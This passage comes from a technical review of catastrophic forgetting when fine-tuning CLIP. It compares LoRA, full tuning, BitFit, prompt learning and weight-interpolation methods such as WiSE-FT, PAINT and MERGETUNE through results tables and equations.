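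| Target | Method | Learning rate | Target accuracy | CIFAR-100 retention | Food101 retention | ImageNet-R retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full | 0.00001 | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 0.0001 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Pets | Full | 0.00003 | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% |
| Pets | LoRA | 0.0001 | 89.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| DTD | Full | 0.00001 | 71.8% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% |
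| DTD | LoRA | 0.0001 | 71.2% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 85.5% |
| GTSRB | Full | 0.00003 | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| GTSRB | LoRA | 0.0001 | 80.8% | 67.2% | 97.6% | 95.7% |

On the first three targets, LoRA beat full fine-tuning or came within two points of it, and it retained far more zero-shot ability on every benchmark. LoRA used a higher learning rate each time, so its advantage does not come from smaller steps.

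These results cover one family of models and very short training. An earlier paper by Xia, *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026), trained the same model for 20 epochs on EuroSAT and 30 on Pets. Retention on CIFAR-100 was lower throughout, even though the learning rates were the same or lower:

| Target and method | Six epochs | 20 or 30 epochs |
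|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, full tuning | 41.2% (rate 0.00001) | 21.1% (rate 0.00001) |
| Pets, full tuning | 21.8% (rate 0.00003) | 8.3% (rate 0.00001) |
| Pets, LoRA | 97.7% (rate 0.0001) | 86.2% (rate 0.00005) |

The two studies also differ in batch size and apparently in the number of training images, so the number of epochs may not explain the whole gap. LoRA still leads after longer training, but its retention on Pets is no longer near-perfect. Very low learning rates did not prevent the loss under full tuning either. In the earlier study, CIFAR-100 accuracy after full tuning on EuroSAT averaged 11.28% over four learning rates, the lowest of which was 0.000001. Even if accuracy was zero at the other three rates, it was at most about 45% at the lowest, compared with 60.22% before fine-tuning.

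Other parts of the training recipe matter too. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Xia's model lost more CIFAR-100 accuracy in about 300 updates than Mukhoti and colleagues' model did in about 1,800. One possible reason is that the classifiers were initialized differently. Mukhoti and colleagues started theirs from the text embeddings, while Xia describes only training a linear classifier together with the encoder, and that classifier may have started from random values.

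### What low rank does and does not limit

LoRA's correction $AB$ usually carries a scaling factor $\alpha/r$, so a layer's output for an input $x$ is

$$
W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,ABx
$$

If $Bx=0$, the output is the same as before. $B$ has $r$ rows, so when $r=8$ and $x$ has 768 entries, $Bx=0$ on a subspace of at least 760 dimensions. Inputs from other datasets will rarely lie entirely in this subspace, but a low rank limits the directions in which training can change their outputs.

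A high rank can remove LoRA's protection. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP's contrastive loss, comparing updates to all the weights, LoRA at several ranks, and their own variant, selective LoRA. The last column gives mean zero-shot accuracy on nine other datasets.

| Method | ImageNet | Nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| All weights | 82.5% | 52.8% |
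| LoRA, rank 4 | 80.0% | 64.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 81.7% | 59.5% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 81.6% | 37.4% |
| Selective LoRA, rank 4 | 79.2% | 66.5% |
| Selective LoRA, rank 128 | 81.8% | 61.5% |
| Selective LoRA, rank 256 | 82.3% | 55.4% |

At rank 256, LoRA caused more forgetting than full tuning, although it trained fewer weights (two thirds as many for a 768 × 768 matrix). This may be due to the optimiser, AdamW, which moves each entry of $A$ and $B$ by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the rank. Each entry of $AB$ is a sum of $r$ products, where $r$ is the rank, so a higher rank produces a larger update unless the scaling factor falls as the rank rises. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, so their result may reflect the update's size more than its rank. There is no clear trend among low ranks. In Xia's earlier study, CIFAR-100 accuracy after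 tuning on EuroSAT was 40.5% with rank 4, 47.3% with rank 8 and 39.4% with rank 16.

Selective LoRA gives each correction a score $s_\ell$ and switches the correction off if the score is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$
W_\ell=W_{0,\ell}+\mathbb{1}[s_\ell\ge\tau]\,A_\ell B_\ell,\qquad
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda\sum_\ell|s_\ell|
$$

The penalty pushes the scores towards zero, so a correction stays on only if it helps enough with the target. Because a switch has no useful gradient, training treats it as a smooth function when computing the updates. CLIP has 144 possible corrections, six in each layer of both encoders, and training left only three to nine active. Most were in the later layers of the image encoder.

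Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not look for the corrections that cause the least forgetting. They fine-tuned DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, on CIFAR-100 and compared the method's choices with random ones. The learned choice raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about two points but preserved accuracy on ImageNet categories only slightly better. Keeping few corrections active therefore seems to protect old abilities more than selecting particular ones does.

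### Steering the update away from dominant directions

Another variant, Comp-LoRA, restricts the directions of the update within each layer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Subspace Low-Rank Adaptation of Vision-Language Models for Few-Shot Classification*, start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$
W_0=\sum_i \sigma_i\,p_i\,q_i^\top
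$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $q_i$, multiplies that by $\sigma_i$, and sends the result out along $p_i$. The $q_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $p_i$. Wang and colleagues assume that the parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ hold most of CLIP's general ability to match images with text. They set aside the 16 largest of 512 and collect the remaining directions in the matrices $P_c$ and $Q_c$. Apart from a scaling factor, the layer then computes

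$$
W_0x+P_c\,AB\,Q_c^\top x
$$

For an input along one of the 16 dominant directions, $Q_c^\top x=0$, so the correction has no effect.

After training on a small set of ImageNet images, Comp-LoRA averaged 66.80% on ten other datasets, compared with 65.30% for ordinary LoRA and 64.99% for the original CLIP. Both methods raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to about 73.4%. Ordinary LoRA did not lower the average on the other datasets, although Wang and colleagues present Comp-LoRA as a remedy for severe forgetting. Ordinary LoRA's largest loss was 1.8 points, on EuroSAT. The test was mild because they used rank 2, and most of Comp-LoRA's advantage is further improvement on the other datasets rather than less forgetting.

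Evidence from other kinds of model partly supports the assumption about dominant directions. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, fine-tuned language models and an image generator with six lightweight methods, then reset some singular directions to their original values. Resetting the dominant ones reduced forgetting the most for all six methods. But in one language model, the same reset lowered LoRA's accuracy in mathematics by 27 points, so the new skill depended on those directions too. They also tested MiLoRA, which starts its correction in the weakest directions but does not confine it there. In their coding experiments, it caused about twice as much forgetting as ordinary LoRA.

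*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) proposes a softer restriction, LaLoRA, which estimates how important each parameter is to the pretrained model's abilities and penalises changes to the important ones.

### Few trainable weights, severe forgetting

Training fewer weights does not guarantee less forgetting. Niss, Vogt-Lowell and Tsiligkaridis (2024), in *Quantified Task Misalignment to Inform PEFT*, compared several ways of fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN). BitFit trains only a tiny part of the model, the biases, which are constants that layers add to their outputs. A-CLIP, their own method, trains only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in the attention layers. "Elsewhere" means the average zero-shot accuracy on other datasets.

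| Trained weights | Learning rate | GTSRB | Elsewhere after GTSRB | SVHN | Elsewhere after SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.7% | 55.4% | 27.3% | 56.2% |
| All | 0.00002 | 96.7% | 51.2% | 96.0% | 44.3% |
| Attention matrices (A-CLIP) | 0.00001 | 95.7% | 54.8% | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| Biases (BitFit) | 0.001 | 95.2% | 28.4% | 95.2% | 16.6% |
| LoRA | 0.00001 | 52.9% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 57.3% |

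BitFit forgot by far the most. Its learning rate was 50 times that of full tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training only biases from that of taking larger steps. The result still rules out the claim that training only a small number of weights is enough to prevent forgetting.

Full tuning on GTSRB lost only about 4 points in Niss and colleagues' experiments, while Xia's full tuning on the same dataset removed 93% of CIFAR-100 accuracy at a similar learning rate. Niss and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose steps shrink when gradients are small. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the same nominal rate can move the weights much further. The average also includes MNIST, which training on house numbers can improve.

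### Learning a prompt with both encoders frozen

Prompt learning changes none of CLIP's weights, yet accuracy on absent classes can still fall. A method called CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors, so that the text for category $c$ becomes

$$
t_c=[v_1,\ldots,v_M,\ \text{name of }c]
$$

The vectors don't have to correspond to real words, and all categories share them. Training adjusts them to raise accuracy on the target images while both encoders stay fixed.

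Huang and colleagues also tested CoOp, training it on half the categories of 11 datasets with 16 images per category. Average accuracy on the other categories fell from 74.21% to 63.22%. *A Retrospect to Multi-prompt Learning across Vision and Language* (2025) also reports that CoOp's accuracy drops rapidly on unseen categories.

The learned vectors must have caused this loss by moving the text embeddings of the absent classes so that they matched their images less well. The image features were not damaged, because the image encoder had not changed and every image had the same embedding as before. A bias towards the trained classes cannot explain the loss either, because the test used only the absent classes as candidates. A small change in the prompt can cause such a loss because it affects the text of every category at once.

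A user can easily undo this damage by returning to the original prompt. The damage is also smaller when the vectors have to suit many different categories. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, CoOp trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories averaged 63.88% accuracy on ten other datasets, only 1.1 points below the original CLIP.

CoCoOp, from *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), adjusts the prompt to each image. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the loss on absent classes to 2.53 points, but its average accuracy on trained classes was 2.2 points lower than CoOp's. Adding their Proxy-FDA penalty to CoOp reduced the loss to 0.55 points and raised accuracy on trained classes from 82.69% to 83.16%.

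### Tuning only the last block

The size of an update also doesn't predict the loss when the updates are in different parts of the model. ViT-B/32 processes an image in 12 successive blocks. Xia fine-tuned only the last block on EuroSAT at a learning rate of 0.0001. Measured over the whole encoder, this changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at 0.00003 did, but the model kept 83.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning.

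A plausible reason is that each block works on the output of the one before, so a change in an early block alters the input to all later blocks, while a change in the last block affects no other block. The later blocks may respond to the altered input in ways that don't show up in training on satellite images. This fits Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that a feature penalty works better when it includes the inner layers.

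The result does not prove that later blocks are always the right place to train. Only the last-block run confined the changes to one block, so the runs differ in both the number of trained blocks and their position. A run on the first block alone would help to separate the two effects. Niss and colleagues mention preliminary results in which training the attention matrices of only the first few blocks matched full tuning on the target dataset. They expected this to preserve accuracy on other datasets as well as A-CLIP does, but did not report a test.

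LoRA's success in Xia's study could also come from either the size or the place of its updates, which had low rank and applied only to attention matrices. A-CLIP trains attention matrices with no limit on rank and still kept most of CLIP's accuracy, so the location may account for part of LoRA's benefit.

### Whether retention must cost target accuracy

The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. In Xia's study, LoRA retained 67.2% of CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 7.0% for full tuning, but its accuracy on traffic signs was 80.8%, compared with 94.6% for full tuning. A loss of almost 14 points on the target would be unacceptable for many uses. CLIP's original features distinguish traffic signs poorly, so one would expect the encoder to need large changes for this target.

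Results from language models are similar. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained the text model BERT on several tasks in turn. LoRA reduced average forgetting from 19.9% to 0.6%, but its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full tuning, so it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) argues that many methods only trade learning against forgetting, so those that fit the new data well forget more, and those that forget little underfit.

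Poor training settings can exaggerate the conflict, however. On all four targets, the learning rate selected for LoRA was the highest that Xia tried, so a higher rate or more epochs might have improved its accuracy on traffic signs. In the earlier study, LoRA reached only 19.13% validation accuracy on Pets at a rate of 0.000001. At 0.00005 it reached 91.91%, slightly above the best result for full tuning (91.20%), and the model's CIFAR-100 accuracy was 51.91%, compared with 5.01% after full tuning. Niss and colleagues' LoRA runs appear to have had the same problem. The runs caused no forgetting but improved target accuracy only a little, and the researchers expected that settings with better target accuracy would also cause more forgetting.

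Other methods have learned GTSRB well without a large loss on other datasets. A-CLIP reached 95.7%, one point below full tuning in the same study, and lost less than a point on the other datasets. Proxy-FDA, from Huang and colleagues, reached 97.79% on GTSRB, compared with 98.52% for ordinary fine-tuning. Average linear-probe accuracy on other datasets rose by 1.69 points with Proxy-FDA, whereas it fell by 5.90 points with ordinary fine-tuning. Retention therefore doesn't require the 14-point gap in Xia's study.

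Some loss may remain at the highest target accuracies. On EuroSAT, Xia found that a linear probe reached 85.1% accuracy with no forgetting, tuning only the last block reached 88.6% with 97.1% retention, and LoRA reached 95.2% with 86.4% retention. Full tuning was the most accurate at 97.2% but retained only 41.2%. Averaging its weights with the original ones recovered retention but lowered accuracy somewhat.

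A fair comparison must tune the learning rate separately for each method, then compare retention at similar target accuracy. Few studies do this tuning. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed 64 papers that introduced lightweight fine-tuning methods, and only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main baseline.

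## The view that the lost ability can be restored by combining weights

Developers may not need to prevent forgetting during training if they can undo it afterwards. The simplest way is to keep a copy of the original weights and average them with the fine-tuned ones. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. The combined model has the weights

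$$
\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)
$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model and $\alpha=1$ the fine-tuned one. The second form shows that weight interpolation keeps the direction of the fine-tuning update and shrinks its size. For a LoRA model, interpolation multiplies the correction $AB$ by $\alpha$.

### WiSE-FT

The method of Wortsman and colleagues, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), starts with ordinary fine-tuning from a text-derived classifier. It then averages the encoder and the classifier with their original versions. They recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the data the model will meet, because equal mixing came close to the best result in most of their experiments. They tested it on CLIP ViT-L/14 with images of 336 by 336 pixels:

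| Model | ImageNet | Five ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal mix | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Best $\alpha$ for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

The equal mix outperformed both the pretrained and fine-tuned models in both columns. It also outperformed the fine-tuned model on six other target datasets, by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2.8 points on DTD, a texture dataset.

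Interpolation also makes the training settings matter less. Two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under domain shift differed by as much as 8 points, so the safer rate could not be chosen from ImageNet accuracy alone. Wortsman and colleagues also varied the number of epochs and tried a penalty on distance from the original weights. None of these changes gave a better combination of the two accuracies than varying $\alpha$, which requires no retraining.

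*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) later applied the same averaging to early and late fine-tuning checkpoints of language models, to combine the varied answers of the early ones with the higher single-attempt accuracy of the late ones.

### Why averaging two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a useless one. A tiny example shows why. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

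$$
y=v_1\max(0,\,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,\,w_2x)
$$

With $w=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$, the output equals $x$ for every input. Swapping the two units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$, which computes the same function. But averaging the weights of the two networks gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. When networks start from different random values, nothing ensures that the same unit learns the same role in each.

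Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this effect with the error barrier. Writing $E$ for a network's error rate, the barrier between two networks is

$$
\max_{\alpha}E(\theta_\alpha)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(\theta_0)+E(\theta_1)\big]
$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error barrier between them is about zero. (The monograph *Model Merging* (2026) uses loss instead of error rate.) Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from identical random weights, changing only the order of the images and the random alterations made to them. Except for a small digit classifier, averaging the two networks' weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared when the two copies shared the early part of training, which was the first 3% for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and about 20%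 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version share all of pretraining. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found generally no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and concluded that pretraining leads both into one flat basin of the loss. WiSE-FT differs in that one of its two models has had no fine-tuning at all, so their errors on the target can be far apart. Wortsman and colleagues therefore checked a slightly different condition:

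$$
\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\alpha)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_1)
$$

Using the fine-tuned model for a random fraction $\alpha$ of the images and the original model for the rest gives an expected accuracy of $\alpha$ times the fine-tuned model's accuracy plus $1-\alpha$ times the original's, without averaging any weights. On ImageNet and its five variants, interpolating the weights with the same $\alpha$ was at least as accurate for every $\alpha$.

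If fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, the outputs change roughly in proportion, so averaging the weights is close to averaging the outputs. We can apply this to the invented dog, cat and airplane example, in which fine-tuning on dogs and cats made the model call an airplane a dog. Averaging the similarities before and after fine-tuning gives:

| Photograph | "dog" | "cat" | "airplane" | Answer |
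|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.185 | Dog |
| Airplane | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.225 | Airplane |

The combined model classifies the airplane correctly again, and "dog" leads "cat" by 0.08 on the dog photograph, compared with 0.03 before fine-tuning. Any $\alpha$ below about 0.78 gives the right answer for the airplane. Partly restoring the old similarities can be enough to correct an answer, because a classifier only has to rank the right answer first.

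The two models also tend to be confident about different images. Wortsman and colleagues studied this with a version of CLIP in which they had trained only the classifier, so averaging weights was the same as averaging outputs. The trained classifier had a larger gap between its two highest scores than the original on ImageNet, but a smaller gap under domain shift. When the two disagreed, the average therefore tended to follow the trained classifier on ImageNet and the original on most of the shifted datasets.

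This explanation also implies that interpolation should fail if the models don't share a starting point, or if fine-tuning has moved the weights so far that the outputs no longer change smoothly along the line between the two models' weights. Large learning rates and long training make the second more likely.

### PAINT

WiSE-FT changes the classifier, so the result handles only the target's categories. PAINT (patching with interpolation), the method of Ilharco and colleagues, keeps the text-derived classifier frozen, fine-tunes the image encoder for 2,000 updates, and interpolates only the encoder. It also chooses $\alpha$ from data. The user needs labelled validation images for the target and for a "supported" task that stands for everything the model should keep, and takes the value with the highest average accuracy on the two:

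$$
\alpha^\star=\arg\max_{\alpha}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\alpha,\,D_{\text{target}})+\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_\alpha,\,D_{\text{supported}})\big]
$$

"Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights" tests PAINT on nine target tasks where a linear probe beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 points: car models, textures, two sets of aerial and satellite images, traffic signs, scenes, two sets of digits, and distances in driving scenes (KITTI). It uses ImageNet as the supported task, on which accuracy should be preserved. PAINT raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 points when applied to each target separately, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

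Early stopping, lower learning rates and penalties on weight change gave trade-offs that interpolation could match just by varying $\alpha$. For the penalty, a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the target loss near $\theta_1$ is a bowl with the same curvature $h$ in every direction, and add the L2SP penalty with strength $\lambda$:

$$
\min_\theta\;\tfrac{h}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2
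\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\theta=\frac{h\,\theta_1+2\lambda\,\theta_0}{h+2\lambda}
$$

The solution is the interpolated model with $\alpha=h/(h+2\lambda)$. Each penalty strength $\lambda$ corresponds to one mixing coefficient $\alpha$, but trying another strength requires retraining. Real losses curve more in some directions than in others, so the match is only approximate.

PAINT worked better on larger models. Ilharco and colleagues compared the accuracy from the best single $\alpha$ with the accuracy from a separate $\alpha$ for each of the two tasks, and found that the gap narrowed as models grew. Fine-tuning also changed the features and weights of larger models less, which presumably makes them easier to repair. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP without any repair, the larger one lost about as much zero-shot accuracy as the smaller. Size may therefore help more with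 restoring the ability than with keeping it during training. CLIP models with ResNet encoders benefited less from PAINT than vision transformers of similar size.

### Transfer to untrained classes

Patching a model on some categories can improve it on others. Ilharco and colleagues split the categories in each of the nine datasets into two groups and patched ViT-L/14 on one group. Accuracy on the other group rose every time, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. The gain was 16.1 points for house numbers and 2.4 for scenes.

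These gains may not come entirely from interpolation. The test seems to have included only the second group's class names as candidates. In that setting, Mai and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning, without any weight averaging, often also improves accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data. A harder test, with both groups' names as candidates, would show whether interpolation also removes the bias towards trained classes.

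Results across datasets are easier to attribute to interpolation. Patching on EuroSAT's satellite images lowered accuracy on RESISC45's 45 classes of aerial scenes by only 1.3 points. Mukhoti and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered RESISC45 accuracy by 28 points, though they used the smaller ViT-B/32. Patching on RESISC45 raised EuroSAT accuracy by 10.2 points.

Two further experiments with ViT-L/14 tested patching on weaknesses of CLIP itself. CLIP often classifies a picture by a word written in it instead of by the object shown, so it can label a cat with a note saying "dog" as a dog. Ilharco and colleagues generated such pictures by adding wrong class names to scene photographs. Patching on them improved accuracy on 110 real photographs of labelled objects by 41 points, although the training data contained none of the categories in those photographs. ImageNet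 accuracy fell by less than one point. They also patched the model to count 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects. Its accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a point.

### The price on the target dataset

Combining weights does not always preserve target accuracy as well as it did for WiSE-FT. Xia averaged the encoder weights of ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on EuroSAT equally with the original weights. Over three newly trained runs, retention on CIFAR-100 rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, or from about 27% accuracy to 56%. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 94.5%, compared with 97.2% for full tuning in the main experiment. LoRA had produced a similar trade-off in that experiment.

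The loss of nearly 3 points may come from the classifier. Wortsman and colleagues average it along with the encoder, but Xia describes interpolating only the encoder, which would leave the trained classifier matched to features the model no longer produces.

Xia also warns that the recovery does not prove that changes in attention or features caused the forgetting, because interpolation moves everything back at once. The recovery also does not show that the fine-tuned model still had the lost ability, since half of the new model's weights come from the original.

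### Old and new categories in one list

Tu and colleagues tested interpolation where the model must choose among trained and absent classes together. On Office-Home, with 30 of 65 kinds of object in the training data, averaging the weights barely helped unless they had frozen the classifier during fine-tuning:

| Model | All 65 classes | 35 absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.9% | 65.7% |
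| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary, weights averaged | 53.6% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary, outputs averaged | 67.5% | 50.9% |
| Frozen classifier | 64.3% | 43.4% |
| Frozen classifier, weights averaged | 69.8% | 60.4% |

Mai and colleagues' account of biased logits suggests that averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original weights removes only part of the bias, and that the remaining bias can still be larger than the difference between the logits of the right class and a wrong one. Averaging the two models' output probabilities works better, presumably because a probability cannot exceed 1 however inflated its logit is, but it requires running both models on every image.

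The good result with a frozen classifier supports PAINT's design, but accuracy on absent classes stayed 5 points below its original level. These networks were ResNet-50s trained on Office-Home itself, but CLIP has the same problem. On nine VTAB datasets, Tu and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original CLIP with those of CLIP models they had already trained using their own averaging method and a regulariser. This raised accuracy on absent classes from 38.3% to 46.0%, still well below the original 52.3%.

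### Choosing the mixing coefficient

PAINT needs labelled examples of what the model should keep, and nobody can list everything that CLIP recognises. Ilharco and colleagues tested how much the choice of supported task matters by selecting $\alpha$ with one dataset and evaluating on another. The average of target and supported accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, and usually by much less. The five datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and Food101. Four of them show everyday objects and animals and the fifth shows dishes, so the result is reassuring mainly about recognition of common things. Fine-tuning often most harms recognition of specialised subjects such as flower species and car models, which an $\alpha$ tuned on ImageNet may not protect.

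Using $\alpha=0.5$ avoids the need for such data, but it may reduce target accuracy for no benefit or restore too little of the lost ability. Wortsman and colleagues leave finding the best value for a given distribution to later work.

### Several datasets in a row

Forgetting is harder to repair when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly. With training data for all nine targets at once, PAINT produced a single ViT-L/14 whose average accuracy was within 0.5 points of that of separate specialised models. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the datasets one after another, Ilharco and colleagues interpolated the weights after each dataset and used the result as the next starting point. For ViT-B/32, the average of target and ImageNet accuracy ended 11 points above the original model's. Without interpolation, it ended 4.6 points below. Some forgetting still accumulated with interpolation, especially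 in smaller models.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models with Model Fusion*, report a much weaker result for WiSE-FT. They trained CLIP on 11 datasets in turn, with five images per category, and measured its accuracy on the datasets it had not yet been trained on. The original model averaged 69.4% on these. Plain fine-tuning lowered this to 51.2%, and WiSE-FT raised it only to 57.7%. Recovery was again poor for specialised subjects such as car models, where accuracy was 64.7% for the original model, 30.0% after plain fine-tuning and 37.3% with WiSE-FT.

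Their own method, ConDU (continual decoupling-unifying), fine-tunes the original CLIP separately on each dataset and stores the weight changes in compressed form. For each weight, it adds up the changes from all datasets to find the dominant sign, then keeps the largest change with that sign. Call the resulting vector of changes $\delta$. Each dataset $i$ also gets a mask $M_i$, which marks the weights whose change had the same sign as $\delta$, and a scaling number $\lambda_i$. ConDU can then rebuild an approximate specialist:

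$$
\theta_i\approx\theta_0+\lambda_i\,M_i\odot\delta
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For an image from an unfamiliar dataset, the original CLIP finds which training datasets it most resembles, and the method adds up the logits of those specialists.

With full training sets, ConDU averaged 70.8% on datasets it had not yet been trained on. Gao and colleagues call this 5.5 points better than the original CLIP, but their average for CLIP includes a difficult dataset of aircraft models, which the 70.8% leaves out because training starts with it. On the same ten datasets, the gain is 1.4 points. Final accuracy on all 11 datasets was 87.1%, compared with 89.2% for separate models. However, ConDU has to store the masks and run several networks for an unfamiliar image.

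### Training towards a point between the models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, argue that plain averaging is unreliable because the original and the fine-tuned model can lie too far apart for a good straight path between them. They continue training to find a third set of weights, $w$, with a low-loss path to each. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}$ be the pretraining loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ the loss on the target dataset. The ideal objective averages over random points on both paths:

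$$
\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}\big(\theta_0+\alpha(w-\theta_0)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}\big(\theta_1+\alpha(w-\theta_1)\big)\Big]
$$

The first term would require CLIP's pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released. They therefore approximate it near $\theta_0$:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0)^\top(w-\theta_0)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}(w-\theta_0)^\top H\,(w-\theta_0)
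$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the loss. Two assumptions simplify this. Pretraining ended near a minimum, so the gradient is about zero, and the loss curves equally in every direction, so $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Apart from a constant, only the squared distance from $\theta_0$ remains. The loss that MERGETUNE minimises is

$$
\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(w)+\lambda\lVert w-\theta_0\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}\big(\theta_1+\alpha(w-\theta_1)\big)
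$$

The middle term is the L2SP penalty again, and it still penalizes harmless and harmful changes alike. The last term is new and keeps the loss low along the path to the fine-tuned model. The method estimates this term at five or ten evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. Training works best when $w$ starts from a mix with 30% to 60% of the fine-tuned weights, so the method also relies on weight interpolation.

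After full fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Model | ImageNet | Five ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| Ordinary, then interpolation | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| MERGETUNE | 82.3% | 62.3% |
| MERGETUNE, then interpolation | 82.2% | 62.9% |

MERGETUNE beat the original CLIP on all five variants, while plain interpolation fell below it on two. TIES and DARE, which remove some of the weight changes before merging models, did no better than plain interpolation here.

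Wang, Li and colleagues used lighter methods of adaptation than full fine-tuning to test accuracy on categories outside the target data. After prompt learning with CoOp on half the categories in each of 11 datasets, MERGETUNE raised average accuracy on the other half from 63.2% to 74.0%, almost the original CLIP's level. Accuracy on the trained half fell from 82.7% to 80.8%. Most of this recovery appears to come from the distance penalty. For prompts, MERGETUNE without its last term is equivalent to an existing method, KgCoOp, which scored 73.6% on untrained categories and 80.7% on trained ones. Their tests of full fine-tuning cover only domain shift, so they do not show how much accuracy MERGETUNE would recover on unrelated categories in that setting.

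## Whether knowledge is lost or only disconnected from class names

Averaging the old and new weights can restore zero-shot accuracy, but it doesn't show why the accuracy fell. The fine-tuned encoder may no longer distinguish maples from oaks, or it may still distinguish them but place their images where they no longer match the text embeddings for "maple" and "oak". If the encoder has lost the distinction, someone who needs it must go back to the original weights or train on trees again. If only the match with the text embeddings is lost, they could keep the fine-tuned encoder and correct those embeddings, which takes much less work.

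### Two measurements after training on ImageNet

When CLIP ViT-B/16 is fine-tuned on ImageNet, the losses in zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy, the two usual measures, differ by a factor of ten. Han and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy fell by an average of 30.9 points on ten other datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues found that linear-probe accuracy fell by an average of 2.92 points on five other datasets. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning roughly halved both losses, to 15.6 and 1.73 points, so the ratio hardly changed.

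The figures come from different models. Both teams trained for ten epochs with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, but Han and colleagues used batches of 512 images and Mukhoti and colleagues used batches of 128. Mukhoti and colleagues' model, which had the small probe loss, therefore received about four times as many weight updates, which one would expect to increase forgetting.

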